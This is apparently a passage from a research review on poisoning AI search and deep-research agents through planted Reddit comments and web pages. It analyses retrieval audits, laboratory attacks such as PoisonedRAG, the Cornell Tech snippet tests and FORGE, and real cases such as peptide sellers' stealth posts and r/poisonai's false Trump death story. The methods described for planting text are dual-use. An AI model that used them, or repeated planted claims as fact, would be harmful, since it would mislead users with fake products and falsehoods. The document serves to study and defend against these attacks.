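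Mochizuki and colleagues take this to mean that answers reflect low-barrier pages only weakly, though the pages still have some influence. The test could easily miss that influence. If a model reads in the coffee thread that someone's Ostrel has never jammed, and then puts the Ostrel first in a list of grinders, the comment may have determined the order even though no sentence in the answer resembles it.

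### Which comments Reddit Answers selects

Audits of ChatGPT and Gemini can seldom show what the system read and left out. Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, is easier to audit because it lists the comments it draws on, and researchers can download the rest of each thread. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) compares the comments it selected with others from the same threads.

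Researchers took 500 posts from each of 20 subreddits where people ask for advice about money, health, law, technology and relationships. They used a language model to shorten each post to a search question, then submitted all 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. The 30,000 answers drew on 337,690 threads containing 14.68 million comments.

Repeating a question often retrieved different threads. Two runs retrieved exactly the same threads 41.8% of the time for questions from the ten larger subreddits and 24.6% of the time for the ten smaller ones. When the threads from a larger subreddit's question matched, 89.6% of the answer pairs had nearly identical wording, compared with only one of 8,657 pairs when the threads differed. Most of the variation therefore arises in retrieval. A planted comment could be missing from one answer and present in the next because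 only the second run found its thread.

Within a thread, the best predictor of selection was the comment's score, which reflects users' votes. The typical selected comment outscored 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected one outscored 45%. An increase of one standard deviation in this ranking was associated with 2.88 times the odds of selection, equivalent to going from a 10% chance to about 24%. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of those selected.

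More formal comments were also more likely to be selected, with 49% higher odds for a one standard deviation increase in formality. Directive language, such as "you should", was associated with only 7% higher odds, and comments written as personal experience had 21% lower odds. Reddit voters have similar preferences, which explains part of this pattern, but the associations with formality and personal experience remained when Goyal and colleagues controlled for score and position in the thread.

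Reddit Answers then removed most of the personal voice that remained. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers built from them. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used few such words (0.3% and 0.9%) when they answered 1,000 of the same questions. Those two models hardly ever cited Reddit, so their answers show their general style, not how they would rewrite a particular comment.

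### What this means for planted text

Voting gives Reddit Answers some protection. If coffee drinkers recognize a comment about the Ostrel as advertising and vote it down, it will probably not appear in an answer. But if the comment fools them and they vote it up, the AI summary shows it to more people. The system also has no obvious way to tell honest votes from dishonest ones.

Reddit Answers' preference for formal advice is more worrying, because a polished general recommendation may have no experience behind it. An owner's account of two years with her own grinder is evidence, though only from one kitchen, but it is further from the style that Reddit Answers favours. Goyal and colleagues did not plant comments or check whether existing ones were honest, so they cannot tell whether Reddit Answers selects promotional comments more often in practice.

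Removing the first person also removes a warning to the reader. "My Ostrel hasn't jammed in two years" is clearly one person's experience, and the reader may wonder who that person is, while "The Ostrel handles light roasts without jamming" sounds like an established fact. Reddit Answers does link its quotations to the original comments, so a careful reader can check them.

The selection results are associations, so formal and popular comments may be selected partly because they also answer the question directly. Goyal and colleagues partly tested this by looking only at direct replies to the original post. The effects of score, formality and personal experience remained, though the last two were weaker. Whether these effects carry over to other products is less certain, because an outside system that receives only a snippet of a thread may not have the vote counts.

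### What predicts a citation

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) used the APIs of GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar to ask the same questions every day for 90 days, from 24 June to 21 September 2026. One set had 651 questions about home internet in the United States, and the other had 55 about software that architecture, engineering and construction firms use to prepare proposals. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. The researchers run the monitoring platform that gathered the data, and the questions serve organizations that use it, so neither set is a sample of what the public asks.

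GEO consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions to a page. In a comparison across websites, pages about home internet with such a block received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Compared with other pages on the same website, they received 3.4% fewer, a difference that chance could explain. The blocks look effective because they are more common on websites that AI systems already cite often. Summary boxes, author details and faster loading also lost their apparent benefit when pages were compared within the same website.

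Of the page properties measured, only the match between a page's text and the questions was linked to citations in every test. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the question had 15.5% more citations. But all the measured properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website.

Chen and Koudas sent the 651 questions through the APIs another 13 times and recorded the searches. ChatGPT rewrote each question into about four searches, received 26 pages on average and cited three of them. All 22,315 addresses it cited had appeared in its search results, so in this test it never cited an address from memory. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its results and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

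How often a page appeared in these results, and how often it ranked near the top, explained 32% of the variation in citations. Most of the selection therefore takes place in the search, but this does not explain why the search returned those pages. Pages closer in meaning to the rewritten searches tended to rank higher, but the correlation was weak (0.20, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly). Chen and Koudas conclude that the ranking also uses signals they could not observe.

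The rewritten searches also change from run to run. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their searches and 15% of their cited pages. Outsiders can't use an ordinary search engine to predict which pages will be retrieved, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. This weakens the part of Mochizuki and Noguchi's study that used Brave search results as a stand-in for the pages the AI systems had retrieved.

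Reddit supplied 2.2% of ChatGPT's citations and 13.1% of Gemini's in answers about home internet. ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads without citing them. A thread's odds of being cited were only 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank. Reddit comments can therefore reach the model much more often than Reddit's share of citations suggests.

Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named the brand either. They attribute this to the model's memory, and they have some evidence for it. Given equal support from citations, brands that the model recommended without searching had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in its answers. However, some of the names could have come from pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite, including Reddit threads.

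ChatGPT's mentions of little-known brands were much more strongly associated with outside pages. In the software questions, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For the large internet providers, the odds were 4.2 times as high. If the relationship is causal, one false page could do more damage where the model has little information about the subject.

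### Why audits and trackers disagree about OpenAI

Goyal and colleagues also put 1,000 of their advice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through the API, once with search optional and once with search required. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations, or 0.4%, led to Reddit. The models linked much more often to official and medical sites, such as those of the US tax authority and Britain's National Health Service. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between companies in deep-research products, where user-generated pages supplied 12.1% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's.

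The table compares the audits of OpenAI's models with the tracking firms' figures for ChatGPT. The figures from the two political studies cover all low-barrier sites, so Reddit's share in those studies can be no higher.

| Source | Answers collected | System | Questions | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki and colleagues | 4 Sept 2025 | GPT-5, API | Japanese politics | 7.2%, all low-barrier sites |
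| Tinuiti | Jan 2026 | ChatGPT | Shopping and other commercial topics | Just above 5%, Reddit |
| Mochizuki and Noguchi | May 2026 | GPT-5 with search | US and Japanese politics | At most 0.1%, all low-barrier sites |
| Chen and Koudas | 24 June–21 Sept 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano, API | Home internet | 2.2%, Reddit |
| Promptwatch | 18 July–7 Aug 2026 | ChatGPT | Tracked prompts | 3.83%, Reddit |
| Goyal and colleagues | Probably July–Sept 2026 | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, API | Personal advice | 0.4%, Reddit |
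| Meltwater | Oct 2026 | ChatGPT | Broad set of prompts | About 0.4%, Reddit |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the figures come from the same period. Goyal and colleagues' 0.4% matches Meltwater's figure for October 2026, after ChatGPT's Reddit citations had collapsed. The spring figures conflict more. Ahrefs found Reddit in 19.1% of ChatGPT's American answers in March, but two months later GPT-5 cited almost no low-barrier sites of any kind.

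Models often answer without searching when search is optional, which explains why an audit finds few links but not why so few of them lead to Reddit. GPT-4o-mini searched for only 3.6% of the advice questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%, but answers written without a search have no citations, so they cannot change Reddit's share. In Goyal and colleagues' data, that share fell from 1.4% of citations (11 of 762) when search was optional to 0.2% (7 of 4,170) when it was compulsory.

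There is good evidence that AI search APIs and consumer apps cite different sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares answers to the same mental-health questions from three consumer products and three APIs. OpenAI's API model, gpt-5.4-mini, cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in its English answers alone. Part of that difference may be due to the model, since ChatGPT does not necessarily run gpt-5.4-mini.

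*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares a chat interface with an API on questions designed to test for social bias. Of all the URLs cited by either, the chat interface cited 72% and the API 31%, so only about 3% appeared in both. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also concludes that an API does not reliably show which sources consumers see. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API only partly reproduces ChatGPT's sources, though it matches websites better than individual pages. Reddit's share of citations is counted by website, so API-based estimates of it may be more accurate than these page-level comparisons suggest.

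An API does not necessarily show less of Reddit than the app does. Reddit supplied 13.1% of Gemini's citations in Chen and Koudas's API data, but only about 0.15% in Tinuiti's January figures for the chatbot and 4.0% in Meltwater's on 1 October. Different questions may account for some of this gap.

Chen and Koudas's 2.2% for OpenAI's API is also close to an estimate for ChatGPT from Promptwatch's data. If Reddit's share was 3.83% from 24 June to 7 August, about 2.5% for the next six days and 0.52% from then until 21 September, the average over the 90 days would be 2.3%. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the two sources used different questions and the estimate extends Promptwatch's figures beyond the dates it measured. But it shows that an API audit and a commercial tracker need not conflict.

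A question's subject affects which sites a system cites, even when the model and method stay the same. GrowByData's retail figures varied widely by product, and GPT-5 relied on party websites much less for questions about the Republicans than for questions about opposition parties. A question about a party's policy has an obvious official source, so subject is a plausible reason for the near-zero result in May. It is less convincing as an explanation for the advice questions, since all of them came from Reddit posts. Many concerned tax, health or law, where official pages are easy to find, but others were about marriage or careers.

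Accurate counts taken a month apart can disagree because ChatGPT's Reddit citations fell suddenly twice. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* also found that retrieval differed between ChatGPT settings from version 5.2 to 5.5. In the political audits, GPT-5's low-barrier share in Japan fell from 7.2% in September 2025 to at most 0.1% in May 2026 under the same model name. That could reflect a change in OpenAI's search, but the researchers also changed the questions and some of the parties.

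The idea that the API changed when the app did is still a guess. Chen and Koudas collected data daily through the August 2026 collapse in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations, and they say they are releasing the data. Plotting Reddit's daily share of the API's citations would show whether it fell in the same week.

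## Laboratory tests of planted text in retrieved pages

In a laboratory test, researchers add a text to the material an AI search system reads, ask the system questions, and check whether its answers repeat the text. Audits count the pages a system cites, but they can't show how one false comment would affect an answer, because the researchers don't control what the pages say.

This method comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using texts fetched from a database. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe their attack as the first to corrupt the database. They picked a set of M questions and a false answer R_i for each question Q_i, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive. They then added a set of planted texts, Γ, to the database D. A program called a retriever, E, scores how similar each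 text is to the question and passes the best matches to the language model. The success rate is

(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i],

where 1[...] counts 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't. In one dataset, five planted texts per question were enough to produce the false answer 97% of the time, in a database of about 2.7 million genuine texts. That sounds like a tiny dose, but the model never sees the 2.7 million texts. It sees only the few that the retriever passes on, and planted texts that closely match the question can make up much of that selection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the dose to one text per question and still changed the answers on several datasets.

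### What changes on the open web

The attacker in PoisonedRAG knows the exact question and can add texts to the database, which the system searches once. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, explains why results from this setup may not carry over to deep-research agents. An agent writes its own search queries, so an outsider knows at most the topic. A commercial search engine ranks the pages, and outsiders can't inspect how. The agent also searches many times. Repeated searching can reduce the influence of one false page by turning up genuine ones, or increase it if the agent reads the false page early and plans around it.

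Luo and colleagues also say that RAG attacks assume access to the retriever. Some do, but Zou and colleagues got their 97% without it.

The open web is much easier to write to than a company's document store, which has a curator. Almost anyone with an account can comment on a Reddit thread. In 23 of the 34 surveyed studies, however, the attacker publishes new pages, which then have to rank in search results. Only three consider an attacker who edits or adds to an existing page that already ranks well. One of the three, the Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on planted forum comments.

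### Different wordings, same pages

The Cornell Tech study starts from the idea that an agent's searches keep returning the same few Reddit threads and YouTube pages, however people word a question. Someone who comments on one of those pages can therefore reach many readers without knowing what they will ask.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves a given page:

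recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves it / all questions on the topic.

If an agent retrieved the coffee thread for 6 out of 10 questions about grinders, the thread's recurrence would be 0.6. The YouTube video that OmniThink fetched for all 11 questions in one product comparison had a recurrence of 1. A page with high recurrence has many chances to affect answers, but the agent may not use it.

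The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents: STORM, OmniThink, and Co-STORM, a version of STORM in which several AI agents discuss the subject before writing. User-generated pages made up 16.7% of the URLs Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. Because STORM searches most widely, it retrieved the most user-generated pages, about five per question, compared with two for Co-STORM and between one and two for OmniThink. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages in every system.

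Outsiders can see only the citations of the two commercial agents in the study. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, compared with 17% to 19% for the open agents. Gemini also cited the same pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, which it cited 19 times across the 33 questions on that topic.

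Every open agent had at least one recurring page in 10 or more of the 11 topics, but a page counted as recurring if it came up for as few as two questions, and the questions within a topic were very similar. The researchers started each topic with one to three questions, such as where to find the best Mexican food near Austin, and had a language model reword each one ten times. The results show that an agent often finds the same page when a question is reworded. They are weaker evidence of whether two people with different concerns about Austin restaurants would both get that page.

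Recurring pages also differed between agents. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 (about 20%) of the 181 recurring pages that either found, even though both searched Google through the same service. Their overlap with ChatGPT could be much smaller, since few of the pages ChatGPT retrieved in Chen and Koudas's test were in Google's top 50.

### Altering a page on its way to the agent

To test the effect of planted text, Zhang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and its search service. For each topic and agent, they selected a user-generated page to alter. The program acted only when a search returned that page, adding a short text that promoted an invented product, business or service before the agent saw the page. It didn't change the live web, so the public couldn't see the false text.

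Because the names were invented, models could not have learned them from training data. When Co-STORM listed Sol Azteca, a made-up restaurant in Austin, among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and linked to a Reddit thread, the planted text was the only plausible reason.

The main test added about 13 words to the search snippet for one page. Snippets are normally about 25 words long. For Co-STORM, the formula from the opening section gives

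Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E] = 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%.

The altered snippet reached the agent in about 61% of runs, and about 31% of reports named the invented target. The table gives both rates for all three agents, along with two tests in which the researchers altered three pages per topic.

| Test | Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
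| One page, snippet | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| One page, snippet | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three pages, snippets | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Three pages, snippets | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Three pages, snippets | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Three pages, full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Three pages, full threads | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
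| Three pages, full threads | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

According to the study's detailed results, its best-known figure, 38% to 51%, is the share of reports that named the target after the agent had already received the altered page. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* correctly states that the figure covers only cases in which the agent received the page. Across all runs, altering one page got the target into 21.7% to 37.1% of reports, which is a better measure of how often one planted sentence changed a report.

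Even that range may be too high as an average over all 176 questions. Co-STORM's 60.6% doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 176, but 77 exposures and 39 mentions in 127 runs would produce all three of its percentages. The average may leave out topics that had no suitable page to alter. If so, 39 mentions across all 176 questions would be about 22%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is whether the agent receives the altered page, not what it does with the text afterwards. This holds for Co-STORM's citations, since Co-STORM cited the page every time it received it. Whether an agent mentioned the target depended on both steps. In the one-page test, Co-STORM never received the altered page in 39.4% of runs, and in another 29.9% it received the page but didn't name the target. OmniThink's figures were similar, at 42.6% and 35.7%. Only STORM received the page without naming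 the target (39.1% of runs) more often than it failed to receive the page (23.8%).

### Full threads instead of snippets

In the snippet test, the program always put the planted sentence into the preview, although a real search engine might choose another comment. The exposure figures for snippets are therefore probably too high for a comment buried in a long discussion.

The researchers also ran a test with complete Reddit threads, which avoids this problem. They took the threads from a public archive because Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make. They added about 130 words to the end of each altered thread, which typically had about 1,000 words originally. Planted text is less likely to be read there, since an agent that shortens a long page may drop the end. The planted words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of all the text the agents received.

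In the full-thread test, 29.7% to 52.5% of the reports still named the target after exposure. This was 9 to 12 percentage points lower on every agent than in the three-page snippet test, which is the fairer comparison because the full-thread test also altered three pages per topic. Zhang and colleagues compare the results with the one-page snippet test, where the drop looks modest. Co-STORM's mention rate across all runs more than halved, from 40.9% to 18.8%, mainly because it received altered text much less often.

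Surrounding the planted text with genuine comments therefore gives some protection, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named something that doesn't exist. The full-thread figures are probably the best guide to products that can read whole Reddit discussions, whether through a licence or their own crawlers.

### Why some agents and topics were more vulnerable

All three agents used the same search service and the same writing model, so the differences between them come largely from how they handle what they retrieve. Co-STORM copied every altered snippet into the notes it uses to write its reports. OmniThink selects the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, which left out some of the planted text. In the one-page test, OmniThink cited the altered page in 60.0% of the runs where it received that page, compared with 72.5% for STORM.

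The subject of the question mattered at least as much. When STORM received text promoting an invented alternative to the AAA, an American motoring club that provides roadside assistance, it named the company every time, but it never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside company fits easily into a list of local options, while a language model may be more cautious about recommending an unknown investment. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The rates for product comparisons, 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM, may be low simply because a question about which of two vacuum cleaners is better doesn't call for a third.

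Exposure also varied widely by topic. Questions about cancelling a subscription or choosing a dating app often led to forum threads. On the topics of supplements for building muscle and losing weight, Co-STORM and STORM never received an altered page, perhaps because the search results came mostly from health authorities and other edited sites.

The order of the topics is uncertain because each one had so few runs. For questions about cancelling Xfinity, Co-STORM named the invented service in 7 of 17 exposed runs (41.2%) in the main test and 13 of 18 (72.2%) in a separate test with a text of about the same length. Chance could explain most of that gap, and small changes in the planted text may have added to it.

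### The supplement test

After moderators of a subreddit about supplements reported similar manipulation, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test based on real users' questions. They collected Reddit posts from the previous two years in which people were deciding whether to take a particular compound, and kept only posts about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. US regulators had not approved most of these compounds. A language model turned the posts into 460 plain questions, one per post. Co-STORM answered them from search snippets, and the planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

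Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the fake compound in 46 reports (10%). When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, about as often as in the main test. The overall rate was lower because Co-STORM received the text only about a third as often. The researchers attribute this drop in exposure to the greater variety of questions, which supports the suspicion that rewording the same few questions had raised exposure in the main test.

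The 10% figure is therefore a more realistic estimate for varied questions on one subject, though it may be high for health questions in general. All the questions came from Reddit, where people may have asked them because other sources contained little relevant information.

The study describes these reports as recommending the fake compound, but it counted any report that contained the name. One published example says that some users had switched to the compound and had better results, which is weaker than telling the reader to take it. It could still lead someone to look for a product that doesn't exist, and a dishonest seller could sell any product under that name.

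### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote all the reports in these tests. A current model might detect that no other source mentions Sol Azteca, or search for the name before recommending the restaurant. It might also be better at finding and using small details in long threads, which would help planted text as much as honest comments. The study can't show which effect is larger.

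The researchers also picked topics where they expected agents to read user-generated pages and where manipulation could do harm. This makes sense for studying a risk, but the average can't be generalized to AI search as a whole. A question about a tax deadline or the boiling point of water would probably lead agents to different pages and give less opportunity to introduce an invented product.

The researchers made other choices that gave them a better chance of success than an outsider would have. They selected the pages to alter from records of what the same agents had retrieved for the same questions, and they had most of those questions when they prepared the planted text. An outsider would have to guess the pages and the questions, although the study's results on recurrence suggest that the guesses would sometimes be right.

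The simulated text could not attract downvotes either, and no moderator could delete it. A real comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, which adds another factor to the formula:

Pr[M] = Pr[comment survives] × Pr[E | comment survives] × Pr[M | E].

If half of such comments survived, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%. Nobody knows the survival rate, which surely differs between a busy, closely moderated subreddit and an abandoned thread that still ranks well. The study also covers a single period and doesn't show how long a page keeps its search ranking.

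Zhang and colleagues did not attack a commercial product because they would have had to post false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. Luo and colleagues found no complete poisoning test of a commercial deep-research product in the 34 studies they surveyed. Gemini's 12.1% shows that it uses the kind of page someone could alter, but not how it would treat the altered text. OpenAI's 0.4% is only partly reassuring, because an agent can read a page without citing it, as ChatGPT often did with Reddit threads in Chen and Koudas's data.

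Experiments on other systems don't show a typical success rate. Luo and colleagues describe SafeSearch, an experiment that inserted a single unreliable website into real search results across 300 test cases. The most vulnerable system failed in 90.5% of them. They also cite work in which agents often reduced the effect of a single false page by following up and checking other sources. The 34 studies use more than ten measures of success that can't be converted into one another, so an average of their results would mean very little.

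### When a false source changes the next search

The Cornell Tech tests measure whether a planted name appears in the final report, but not whether the planted text also changed what the agent looked for next. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this second effect in GPT Researcher, an open deep-research agent.

GPT Researcher runs a first search, uses the results to divide the question into smaller tasks, and searches again for each task. In one example, the question was about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The false documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, which is supposed to produce fusion with sound waves, had replaced it. After retrieving them, the agent could make sonofusion one of its tasks. A search for sonofusion is much more likely to return the other false documents, which then look like independent confirmation.

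The experiment covered 25 questions, with five coordinated false documents for each. The researchers mixed these documents with real search results and ranked everything by how well it matched the search. The agent received only as many documents as the search had originally returned, so a false document had to displace a real one to be included.

Pan and colleagues did not simply count reports that repeated a false claim. They used a language model to extract 30 claims from each report and check which ones matched the false documents. Each claim had a weight from 4, for a simple factual statement, to 8, for a claim that frames the whole subject. Their score is

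total weight of matching claims / total weight of all 30 claims.

With five false documents, the average score was 26.4%, meaning that about a quarter of the reports' weighted content agreed with the false account, not that a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Scores were highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%). The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them on readers, though they say the main patterns held with other weights.

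The researchers saved the task lists from runs with one false document and from runs with five. They then reused each list while changing how many false documents were available to later searches, to separate the effect of the plan from that of later evidence.

| Source of the task list | One false document in later searches | Five false documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
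| Run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more false documents made no difference when the agent used the task list from the one-document runs, presumably because it seldom searched for anything that would bring them up. Changing only the task list raised the score from 14.1% to 22.8%. The extra documents had an effect only when the agent was already searching for related topics. This is good evidence that false sources can do much of their damage early, by changing what the agent searches for.

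The exact sizes are less certain. The bottom-right cell and the main experiment had the same conditions but scored 29.5% and 26.4%, so a difference of a few points may be noise. Pan and colleagues also call their web results an upper bound. Their ranking ignored a site's reputation and a page's age, and it had no spam filter. A search engine that uses these signals might keep out most of the false documents. The test also required five documents that supported one another, which take much more work to plant than a single comment.

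Luo and colleagues report a similar effect in an experiment of 3,520 simulated research runs. Ordinary promotional text had almost no effect, but text that changed the agent's criteria for comparing options made the promoted item the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. The weak result for ordinary promotion seems to conflict with the Cornell Tech study because the two measured different outcomes. A report that lists Sol Azteca fifth among restaurants would count as a mention in the Cornell Tech study but as a failure in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

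### Claims that an agent cannot check

Agents may also repeat planted claims because they have nothing to compare them with. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested this on AI agents that use public write-ups to analyse software security. Agents generally rejected a false claim when the material in front of them contradicted it. When only the model's background knowledge could contradict the claim, the result depended on the model, and a newer model rejected some claims that an older one had accepted. Agents consistently accepted false claims that they could not check against either source.

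This is partly circular, because Park and colleagues used the agents' behaviour to help decide which group some claims belonged to. The general finding is still credible, since agents accepted fewer false claims when better evidence was available. It also suggests that more capable models will solve only part of the problem, because even a model that knows more and reasons better can't check a claim against evidence that nobody has published.

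Subjects with little reliable text, which researchers call data voids, are therefore a particular concern. A few planted pages can dominate their search results. The compounds in the Cornell Tech supplement test are close to being data voids. Even so, Co-STORM was no more likely to name the fake compound after exposure than to name the invented targets in the main test, which included well-covered subjects such as antivirus software and dating apps. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini rarely checked planted claims against other sources, even when it had them. If so, a shortage of evidence would matter more for an agent that does compare its sources. Such an agent could use existing reviews to question a planted comment about a popular coffee grinder, but it might find only the planted comment for a grinder that went on sale last week.

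## Reported cases of planted posts in AI answers

Journalists have reported several cases in which Reddit posts changed, or were meant to change, the answers an AI product gave the public. Unlike the laboratory tests, these cases involve live websites and real users, but the evidence is patchier because nobody controlled what people posted or recorded which pages the product fetched.

### Glue on pizza

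In 2024, Google's AI Overviews answered a question about getting cheese to stick to pizza by suggesting adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traces this suggestion to an old joke by a Reddit user called Fucksmith. Outsiders could not see which pages Google's system had fetched, so the connection is based on the match between the two texts. The match is good evidence in this case because few other people had probably recommended glue.

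Fucksmith wrote the joke before AI Overviews existed, so nobody planted it for an AI system to find, though 404 Media describes Google's AI as "poisoned". The case shows that an old comment can reach an AI answer without anyone trying to put it there, and without the context that warned readers about it. A Reddit user would have seen the username and the other comments in the thread, while someone reading the AI Overview saw a cooking tip from Google.

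404 Media also presents the answer as what Google gets for its licence payments to Reddit, but Google already indexed Reddit's public pages, so its system could have found the joke through an ordinary search without the licence.

### Peptide sellers in a biohacking forum

Fucksmith's post ended up in AI answers by accident, but companies have a reason to plant posts deliberately. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports a complaint from the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. They said that sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. "Peptides" refers to injectable compounds ranging from approved weight-loss drugs to loosely regulated products for building muscle or slowing aging. The moderators called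 the practice answer engine optimization, another name for GEO.

Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the moderators saw posts that did not look like advertisements but led to lively discussions in which brand names came up as if by chance. Many of the accounts looked like those of ordinary members, and some belonged to real people whom companies had paid or rewarded. One moderator said that spotting the campaigns had become a matter of "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent members.

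In late May 2026 the moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone therapy and moved the subject to weekly megathreads, which collect comments in one place. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* calls this a ban on discussing peptides, but the megathreads still allow discussion. The new rule gives moderators fewer threads to watch. But it applies only to new posts, so AI systems can still retrieve older threads, including any with planted comments.

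The moderators' evidence about motive is indirect, because a seller's post praising a peptide would look the same whether it was meant to reach the forum's members, the chatbots or both. Manipulation was also not the only reason for the new rule. In their announcement, the moderators also blamed the forum's problems on a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI by posters.

The moderators' accounts do not show that any AI answer changed. They could see posts and accounts, but not which pages ChatGPT or Google retrieved. Koebler's headline presents the manipulation as fact, but his opening paragraph calls it an attempt. The Cornell Tech supplement test makes it plausible that planted posts can change AI answers, but the text planted in that test was not subject to moderation.

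Tracking firms may already have better evidence. A firm that tracks questions about peptides could check its saved answers to see whether ChatGPT began naming a brand soon after the brand appeared on r/biohackers. The timing alone wouldn't prove that the posts were the cause, because a company that promotes itself on Reddit probably promotes itself elsewhere too. But if the brand never appeared in the answers, that would suggest the campaign had failed.

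### Other covert promotion

Companies other than peptide sellers have also been accused of this. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes "stealth marketing content" from brands that want ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, says that marketers are increasingly experimenting with GEO. It adds that some campaigns try to slip promotional material into conversations that an AI system may treat as genuine discussion.

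Reddit acknowledges that it has a problem with coordinated fake activity and says its own language models now help detect it. The admission is somewhat credible because Reddit sells its data partly as authentic human conversation, but the company also has an interest in showing that its enforcement works. Neither Reddit's statement nor the description of marketers' aims shows how many planted posts reached an AI answer.

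Marketers also have theories about which posts AI systems prefer. Karin Du Chenne of Kantar, a market research company, says in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) that Reddit users speak "in normal human language, and that's what the machines love". Goyal and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Reddit Answers, which was more likely to select formal comments and less likely to select personal experience. Other products may behave differently, but Goyal and colleagues measured the preference, while Du Chenne gave her impression. Some companies may therefore be paying for conversational posts that do little to get them into AI answers.

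### r/poisonai and the rabies story

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that groups that try to poison AI are doing much the same thing as brands. One difference is that the groups admit it. Members of the subreddit r/poisonai post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), an anonymous moderator started the subreddit in January 2026 and gave hatred of generative AI as the only reason. News reports put its membership between 34,000 and 46,000. In one typical post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, US regulators rule that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup.

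A favourite story on the subreddit was that JD Vance, the US vice-president, had died of rabies. In one version, Vance bit Donald Trump before dying, and Trump then died on 7 June 2026. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes AI answers above the search results, repeated the story as news. AdNews quotes its answer as "Donald Trump died, June 7, 2026, from rabies".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates the case to 25 June 2026, the day Dellinger (2026) covered it in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. DuckDuckGo corrected the result, promised updates and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The false answer could have appeared days earlier, and it is unclear how long it was up. AdNews says only that it lasted "for some time", and Tom's Guide confirms that it had stopped appearing.

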